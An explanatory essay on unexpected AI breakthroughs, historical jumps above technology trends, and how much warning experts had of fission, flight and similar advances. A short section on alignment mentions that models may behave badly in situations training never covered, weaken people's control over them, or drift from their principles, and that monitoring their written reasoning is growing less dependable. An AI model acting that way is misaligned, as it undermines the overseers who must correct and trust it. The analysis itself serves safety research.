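# Surprise breakthroughs in AI and the time left for safety work

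## What is a non-obvious breakthrough in AI?

A non-obvious breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a discovery that most informed people did not expect and that greatly increases what AI systems can do or reduces their cost. A recent example may be the work of a research project at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In mid-2023, the project got its first results that convinced its members they could train language models at scale to reason step by step before answering. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls spending that night at the office, trying to come to terms with the prospect of machines smarter than people. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model that reduced the cost of this kind of reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract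 reasoning that many experts, including himself, had thought out of reach.

An idea can be non-obvious even if it looks simple afterwards. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden advances in AI, gives the everyday example of wheels on suitcases, which people could have added many years before anyone did. A breakthrough must also be large, since developers find small improvements all the time. A larger computer doesn't count, however impressive, because developers buy it rather than discover it.

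### How developers build a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, typically asking it to predict what comes next, and an automatic procedure corrects the weights slightly after each error. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the network by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a working program. Rewarding checkable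 outputs has done much to produce models that reason at length.

A paradigm is the broad method used to build the leading AI systems of a period. In the current paradigm, developers train large neural networks on text and then with reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these networks use the transformer, a design from 2017. A breakthrough may add to the paradigm, as reasoning training did, or replace it.

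Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. An algorithm is the procedure that calculation follows, including how the units connect, how errors change the weights, and what earns a reward. With more compute, developers can train a larger network on more data. A better algorithm lets them reach the same performance with less compute, and sometimes produces an ability the old one did not. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although the company probably used less compute to train it.

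Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. They estimate that better algorithms add a gain of between twofold and sixfold a year, but warn that such estimates are highly uncertain. Together, the two trends multiply to a factor of 10 to 30 each year, and a discovery must be large compared with that to stand out. A trick that halves the compute needed for a given performance (a "compute-equivalent gain" of two) is worth roughly two to four months of ordinary progress. A hundredfold reduction would be worth between 16 months and two years.

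Researchers disagree about what drives breakthroughs. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives most of the credit to compute and thinks new algorithms are largely discovered along the way, which tends to happen to those who have the machines. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario at the other extreme, common in discussions a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, perhaps months. If Pachocki is right, a breakthrough is most likely to come from a company that outsiders are already watching, whereas in the small-team scenario it could come from almost anywhere.

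### What alignment research is for

Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be slow or fast.

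Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including when nobody can check them. It is a research problem because no one writes a network's behaviour line by line. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because developers repeat a simple adjustment a huge number of times, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. A system that behaves well throughout training may behave badly in a situation that training never covered. For example, it might do something for its user that has harmful side effects, or weaken people's control over it.

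The current methods are imperfect. Developers reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the effect may not extend to situations they didn't think to include. They also train models on material that encourages good conduct, but a model can learn to bend its principles during later hard, goal-driven training. So OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable as models improve. Reasoning models made the check possible, and a new kind of AI that did not think in words would make it impossible.

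### Surprise, jump, speed and date

People debating breakthroughs often conflate four questions: whether a development surprises people, whether it stands above the past trend, how steep the trend is, and how soon AGI arrives. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, a forum post, separates the last three. Surprise needs separating too, since people use it as a synonym for a jump above the trend. For example, one reader commenting on *Continuity Assumptions*, a post about the same dispute, treats continuity as a question of whether AI's competence will surprise us.

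Whether a breakthrough is a surprise depends on the observer. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* cites Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic, who says that computer chess improved for 40 years by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite agree, because by the standard Elo formula a swing of that size takes about 760 points, or 15 years at the stated pace. But steady improvement can still change who wins within a few years, which surprises people who follow the matches rather than the ratings. Secrecy can also make gradual progress look sudden. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the company that built the Go program AlphaGo made gradual progress internally, but to the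 public it looked instantaneous on the day the program beat the champion Lee Sedol.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise above the past trend, and researchers measure it by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. A jump need not be a surprise. Suppose a company announces that in two years it will switch on a computer a hundred times larger than any other. Available compute will jump above its trend on the day the computer starts running, but people will have known about it for two years. Whether there is a jump also depends on what is measured. Bengio and colleagues recount that language models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This was a jump in arithmetic, while overall performance was improving steadily.

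Progress can also be very fast without a jump. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could finish 80% of the time doubled about every seven months. Measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, it grew from a few seconds to half an hour. A forecaster could have predicted the later points by extending the early trend. Even acceleration doesn't have to break a trend. A single curve that keeps getting steeper fits ten thousand years of world economic growth fairly well, including the Industrial Revolution.

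When AGI arrives depends on how much progress is still needed as well as how fast progress is. Slow, predictable progress will reach AGI soon if current systems are already close, but even a large jump may leave decades to go if they are far away.

The need for a new paradigm also doesn't imply that AGI is far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues this using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. In its usual form, something that has lasted *T* years survives another *t* years with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*). Language models based on the transformer are about nine years old, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the broader technique of training many-layered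 networks, the chance reaches one in four after about five years. These are weak forecasts because the rule uses only age, but they are enough to show that someone can think today's methods inadequate for AGI and still expect it soon.

### Why the difference matters for safety

When researchers can extrapolate AI progress, they can test each generation of systems before the next one arrives, but a sudden jump removes that chance. OpenAI has based much of its safety policy on progress being possible to extrapolate. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, the company explains that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. In that case, developers can only rehearse for the moment and treat current systems with more caution than their power seems to deserve, which is why OpenAI at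 first withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks releasing them helps safety because people learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later example of the method. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that their tests had missed. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The method works only if people can survive and notice the first failures.

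In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan extends the argument to society as a whole. He argues that if weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen them as the models improve, but they get no such practice if the first model they encounter is very strong. An optimist commenting in *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* expects developers to gain experience from each generation without taking too large a leap, but allows that big algorithmic improvements could speed things up and that AI systems improving themselves could overturn this expectation.

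Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* makes a different objection, that continuous progress may still be too fast to manage. It is part of a series in which staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, write in their own names. Forecasters use "continuous" to mean "on the trend", and a trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself expects a world that differs more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. The response takes this to mean centuries of change within a few years, but in OpenAI's statement only the start of the transformation is a few years away. The objection does not depend on that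 reading, because people may foresee an upheaval and still be unable to manage it.

Steady progress does not guarantee a warning either. According to *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, people may get used to slow changes and fail to notice how far AI has advanced, whereas a jump would presumably alert everyone, though possibly too late.

The value of testing one generation of AI systems depends on how different the next generation is and how many months researchers have before it arrives. Fast, steady progress leaves them fewer months, but it may also help, since systems just short of AGI could do a great deal of safety research in a short time. A sudden jump in capabilities is a problem because what researchers learned from the old systems may not hold for the new ones. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, calling insights from earlier models and other training methods useful but not definitive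 for future paradigms. A jump in a narrow skill would do little harm of this kind, but a large, general jump close to AGI would be serious, because the first system that researchers could usefully test might already be too capable to test safely.

A breakthrough could also change the number of leading developers. One group could become the only leader by keeping the method secret, or many newcomers could catch up if the method were cheap and spread quickly. A breakthrough could shorten the time left for alignment research by bringing AGI nearer and by making some work on older systems obsolete.

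## How often has technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

If abrupt jumps are common in other technologies, people have more reason to expect one in AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research project AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It identifies ten events that clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its past trend.

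### How to turn a jump into years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples.

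For each suggestion, they looked for a measure with usable historical data. If someone told them that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger, for example, they might look for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, or the number of fish one hook could catch. They left out many suggestions because they found no data, and still had about fifty to examine or finish.

They then worked out how fast each metric had been improving before a new record, and how many years of improvement at that rate the record was worth. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, but five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. As a formula:

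discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly gain − years since the last value

Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a jump.

Many technologies improve by a percentage each year rather than a fixed amount, and for these the researchers used the rate of exponential growth. In the year 800, the best explosive had about half the power of TNT by weight. By 1942 the best had 1.85 times the power of TNT, a doubling about every 600 years. The atomic bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. That is 11 more doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the old rate.

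The researchers called a jump of at least ten years moderate and a jump of at least a hundred years large. Some trends were too sparse or irregular for anyone to predict the next point, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

### What the researchers found

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in both the speed of passenger travel and the speed at which an army could deliver a weapon. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and 12 of the 38 (32%) had one that was large and clear.

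The table gives some of the largest jumps, along with well-known advances that did not reach ten years.

| Advance | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
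| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | 3 to 6 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | 4, in 2008 |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | under 10 |

The other large, clear jumps were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, a second telegraph cable in 1866, a German long-range gun of 1918, the George Washington Bridge in New York, and the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

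Not all of these jumps came from discoveries. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can produce a jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. By 1919 they could, and they were already about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile broke the record for much the same reason, and Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted it. Other jumps came from unusual demand. The German gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and its shells were small. Armies could perhaps have built one earlier but had no reason to. The *Great Eastern*, which never filled its holds, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel,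 thought a ship that large was a good idea.

Only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed directly from new basic science. The George Washington Bridge is a possible third, since its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory of how stiff a long bridge must be. Penicillin was a famous discovery, but it may not have caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis. It was much less unpleasant than the previous drug but apparently not much more effective in patients who took it, and syphilis deaths were already falling fast before doctors could have used it widely.

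A jump often came with a lasting change of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that people should expect more fast progress after a jump, but warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The faster pace did not last for materials at normal pressure. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that their record stood at 133 kelvin from 1993 until physicists in Houston reached 151, a gain of about half a degree a year, which is close to the rate before 1987.

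### How far to trust the numbers

AI Impacts picked these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper bound for an ordinary trend. The same applies to the average annual chance of a large, clear jump, which was 0.1% per trend.

The published annual rate is also too low for modern times, because some of the trends go back thousands of years, with very few early data points, and nine of the ten events happened in 1858 or later. If all 38 trends had data for every year from 1850 to 2020, the rate for that period would be almost 0.2%. It must be somewhat higher, because many of the series are shorter. The modern rate for trends like these is therefore probably at least twice the published average, although the selection of cases still inflates it.

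The result depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in power per weight, but perhaps no improvement in power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the 1946 cost of an extra bomb at about $17,000 (in 2014 dollars) per ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development. TNT had cost about $10,000 a ton around 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the material, while the nuclear price covers the whole bomb. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, nuclear bombing during the war cost about as much as firebombing per person killed, even including development, and by 1950 it cost about a tenth as much. That is fast progress, but far less than 7,000 years of progress at once.

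Similarly, the telegraph's jump of 2,085 years exists only for short messages. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Jumps were most common in features, such as the size of a ship, that are useful but are not the technology's main purpose. The 16 product features in the collection averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in the metrics they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones. If this is right, a sudden jump in the overall cost or usefulness of AI is less likely than a jump in some narrow skill. The evidence is thin because only three of the metrics measured overall value. None of the three jumped, but they were also among the hardest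 to measure.

The choice of curve matters just as much. The researchers usually fitted either a straight line or an exponential curve. With a straight line, the nuclear jump would be 3.8 million years instead of 7,000. British warships grew in size faster than either curve allows, following something closer to a hyperbola, which becomes infinitely steep at a fixed date. These ships account for 19 of the 88 jumps, but all 19 disappear when a hyperbola is fitted instead, and the *Great Eastern* falls from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

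Early data can also be too thin to define a trend. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet entered ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, while the best earlier entry got about 25% wrong. But the contest was only two years old, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend if we assume the error rate falls in a straight line, four if its logarithm does, and six if one divided by the error rate rises in a straight line. AlexNet therefore counts as a case without a large jump, but with so little history it's weak evidence that progress in AI is smooth.

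Measuring jumps in years also makes them look bigger in slow fields and smaller in fast ones like AI. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure by about four metres. AI Impacts' method counts this as a jump of about 300 years because heights had grown so slowly since prehistory. At AI's current pace of at least tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would require at least a ten-billion-fold gain. A discovery that made training a hundred times cheaper would transform the field but fall far below the ten-year threshold.

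The data probably also contains ordinary mistakes. Grace expected more checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. That confidence seems reasonable for the list of events, but the exact number of years given for each one is much less reliable.

### A count that did not look for jumps

Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose compilers were presumably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each technology, usually on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had a jump. Nineteen probably did, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. Sempere rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in aviation, radar and printing, which gives a first estimate that 24% of technologies have a big jump.

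Sempere then assumed that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and clear in AI Impacts' sense. That left four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to 10%. To get an annual rate, Sempere measured the time to each big jump from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, excluding printing, which jumped before 1750. This suggests a hazard rate (the chance per year of a jump that has not happened yet) of about 1% for a technology that will have one at some point. For a technology picked at random, the rate is about 0.1% a year.

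The agreement with AI Impacts' 0.1% is less impressive than it looks, because Sempere borrowed the fraction of one third from AI Impacts and the two figures measure different things. AI Impacts averaged over individual metrics, some covering thousands of years, while Sempere considered whole technologies over their modern history.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation thought that one third might be too low. AI Impacts investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts confirmed three of those seven, or about 42%. Using that fraction raises the estimate for all technologies from 8% to 10%. Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to tell 42% from 32%. The commenter also noted that some of the technologies, such as robotics, are broad fields that contain many others. A broad field has more chances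 to jump, so the rate for any one technology within it should be lower. Sempere checked the list and found that 24% of both the broad and the narrow technologies had a big jump, although the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps.

Deciding what counts as a jump is harder. AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as a clear jump, because prices had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Sempere thinks this standard is too strict and excludes real jumps that are poorly documented. Sempere's own standard is sometimes loose. Sempere's list counts the transistor as a big jump mainly because of the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, even though by Sempere's account it was worse than its rival in its first years.

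Another commenter doubted that such classifications mean much, since with enough hindsight and metrics a researcher can make anything look continuous. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change came too fast for the people it affected to respond, and doubted that European progress in large ships looked continuous to people in Japan. Sempere answered that radar was on the list for that kind of reason. Engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War, but so quickly that German submarines became much less effective.

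GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, led to a similar dispute. Sempere had suggested that it might be a jump because it had ten times as many weights as the largest model of a few months before. A commenter replied that OpenAI had just spent more to follow a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Sempere checked the published charts and agreed that the error had not fallen faster than expected. GPT-3 may have been a jump in size, and perhaps in spending, but not in method. Several of AI Impacts' jumps also came from a surge in spending, so the count overstates how often discoveries alone cause jumps.

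### What base rate to take from this

A fair starting estimate is that a given measure of a technology has a 0.1% to 0.2% chance each year of jumping a century or more ahead of its trend, or 1% to 2% over a decade. The rate for unexpected discoveries is lower, since they account for only two or three of the ten events. AI Impacts also considers the chance of any particular large jump "quite low" before looking at what might make AGI different.

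Sempere's estimate is higher for AI than for other technologies, with a 30% chance that AI ever has a large, clear jump and, if it does, a rate of 2% a year. This implies about a 5% chance of a jump within ten years. Sempere says the adjustment is a judgement from forecasting experience rather than a principled method, and that it might apply only while humans do the research.

None of these rates covers the jumps that matter most for AI safety, which can be much smaller when measured in years. Even a hundredfold gain in efficiency equals at most two years of AI progress. AI Impacts did not count jumps that short, but its data show how far each new record exceeded the last. Only three of the 88 jumps beat the previous record by more than a hundredfold: nuclear weapons, pellets launched into space in 1957, and a 1999 experiment that slowed down light. So hundredfold steps appear in three of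 the 38 trends, or 8%, even in a collection chosen for its jumps.

Large jumps in AI could be more common than that figure suggests, because the count leaves out jumps equal to less than ten years of progress, and in a fast-moving field even a hundredfold improvement can fall below that threshold. For jumps equal to a year or two of progress, the history of AI is a better guide than the history of bridges and ships.

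## How much warning did experts have of past breakthroughs?

Large jumps are rare, but people could still prepare for one if experts usually saw it coming. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a breakthrough that surprised experts. Scientists had discussed the energy in atoms for three decades when the leading physicist in the field dismissed the idea of using it, twelve years before the first bombs exploded. Powered flight, high-temperature superconductors and public-key cryptography also surprised many experts.

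### The chain reaction before fission

The idea of atomic energy was old by the 1930s, but nobody knew how to release the energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects forecasts going back to 1900. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps lacked only a detonator. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. By then H. G. Wells had written a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs.

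On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was talking "moonshine". In the fuller version given by Badash and colleagues, he limited the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", though people often quote it as a blunder. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. So few protons hit a nucleus that the beam used far more energy than the reactions released, and Rutherford was right that this method would never produce power. The newspapers were less careful, and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. Still, Rutherford seems to have believed something close to that, since a biography records his view that people were unlikely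 ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he thought of a way around the problem while crossing a street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, which would set off four, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains, without any beam to power it.

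Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in March 1934 and later assigned part of it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work, and few physicists were interested. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Szilard's first candidate, beryllium, had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. After another candidate failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

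That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can break into two large pieces. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) calls this totally unexpected, although the evidence had been available for years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

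### From fission to the bomb

The discovery of fission made the chain reaction much easier to think of. Ord counts only two people who had the idea in the six years before the discovery, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

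Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, had thought of a chain reaction but doubted that fission released enough neutrons to sustain one. When Szilard urged him through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to keep the subject secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled this dialogue about twenty years later, so the exact words are uncertain. He thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility and he himself by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

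They could settle the question by experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi also found them in a separate experiment. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

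Szilard had meanwhile tried to stop physicists from publishing such results. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot-Curie that withholding them might become necessary and that he would send a cable if others agreed. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, the French group assumed Szilard had given up, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

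Szilard and his friends kept trying, and on 31 March they cabled Paris to propose that journals receive papers as usual, to record who was first, but delay printing them. The Columbia group held back its papers and leading British physicists promised support, but the French refused. They disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also feared that rivals would get the credit, which would make it harder to raise money for research on nuclear power. And they had seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American group had already announced the same discovery.

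On 22 April 1939, Nature published the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. Weart thinks the plan for secrecy nearly succeeded. But others had thought of the chain reaction so quickly that a secrecy pact might have delayed the news only briefly.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he got Fermi's employers to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart suggests that publishing it could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite, a form of carbon, and the Germans apparently missed it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts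 probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

Even physicists who accepted the chain reaction mostly thought a bomb was far off. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 expected to leave any weapon to the next generation. They pictured a bomb that would need tons of natural uranium, and they were right that such a bomb was impractical. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back. Nine months later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain estimated that "a pound or two" would be enough if the uranium were nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form that splits more easily.

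That estimate was far too low for a practical bomb, since the one dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But it led the British government to take the idea seriously. A British report of July 1941 underestimated the cost of the factories by a factor of more than 40. So the experts first thought a bomb was much harder to build than it was, and later greatly underestimated what it would cost.

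Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, almost four years after the discovery of fission. The bomb came about six and a half years after that discovery. All five major powers that Ord examines (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) started programmes, but only the United States had a bomb before the war ended. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

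A physicist who read the journals therefore had more than six years' warning, while most of the public had none until Hiroshima. Governments made poor use of the time. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the American programme spent only $15 million over the next three years, then more than 100 times as much in the three years after that. Its head filed away the British report without showing it to the scientists. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that prominent names had begun to disappear from the journals, and guessed from this secrecy that the Americans were working on a bomb.

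### Flight, superconductors and secret cryptography

Wilbur and Orville Wright began serious work on flight in 1899. In 1901 their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. According to a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, Wilbur told Orville that year that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of small model wings, and replaced the tables they had been using. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

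Progress was visible before the Wrights flew. In 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model without a pilot for more than half a mile. But his full-sized machine, built with government money, crashed in October 1903 and again nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight. After the first crash, a New York Times editorial suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. By 1905 the Wrights could fly for more than half an hour, but they then stopped for over two years while they looked for buyers and protected their design. Many people didn't believe them until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908.

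With superconductors, physicists were slow to notice the discovery, not to exploit it. The record temperature for conducting without resistance had stood at about 23 kelvin since 1973, and many physicists thought the limit was roughly 30. At an IBM laboratory near Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had been searching since 1983 among oxides, which most of their colleagues considered unpromising. In January 1986 they found one whose resistance began to fall at about 35 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as 26 years of progress.

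Their paper appeared that September with a cautious title that began with "Possible". A group in Tokyo confirmed the result before the end of the year. In early 1987, teams in Houston and Alabama reached 93 kelvin with a related compound, and a group in Beijing independently found a similar one. Experts had almost no warning of the first discovery, but those who took it seriously had a few months' warning of the second, much larger one.

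Outsiders did not learn of the first discovery of public-key cryptography for more than twenty years. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key first. In a public-key system, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors.

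GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. Experts outside government hadn't expected such a method either. In 1975, two years after Cocks found his, a referee advised a computing journal to reject Ralph Merkle's paper on a related scheme, which he had thought of as a student, because the paper was outside the mainstream of cryptography.

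| Breakthrough | A doubt shortly before | Time to a working version | Who pursued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Fermi, early 1939: 10% likely | 9 years from Szilard's idea, 4 from fission | A few laboratories, then five national programmes |
| Powered flight | Wilbur Wright, 1901: fifty years away | Over 4 years from the Wrights' first serious work | The Wrights, Langley and several Europeans |
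| Superconductors above 30 kelvin | Many physicists: near the limit | Under 3 years of searching | Very few before 1986, dozens of groups by early 1987 |
| Public-key cryptography | A journal referee, 1975: outside the mainstream | Nearly 4 years from Ellis's idea | GCHQ in secret, then a few American researchers |

### Is there a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, draws a general lesson from flight and fission in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argues that people who wait for a clear sign that AGI is close before working on alignment will never get one.

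The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone learns at the same time that leaving is socially acceptable. He expects no event in AI to have this effect, because people will always be able to dispute what an advance means.

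He also argues that experts cannot sense how close a breakthrough is. When they say a technology is fifty years away, they often mean that they don't see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed group knows. Experts also tend to judge future work by how hard it would be with today's tools. He estimates that a machine learning student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

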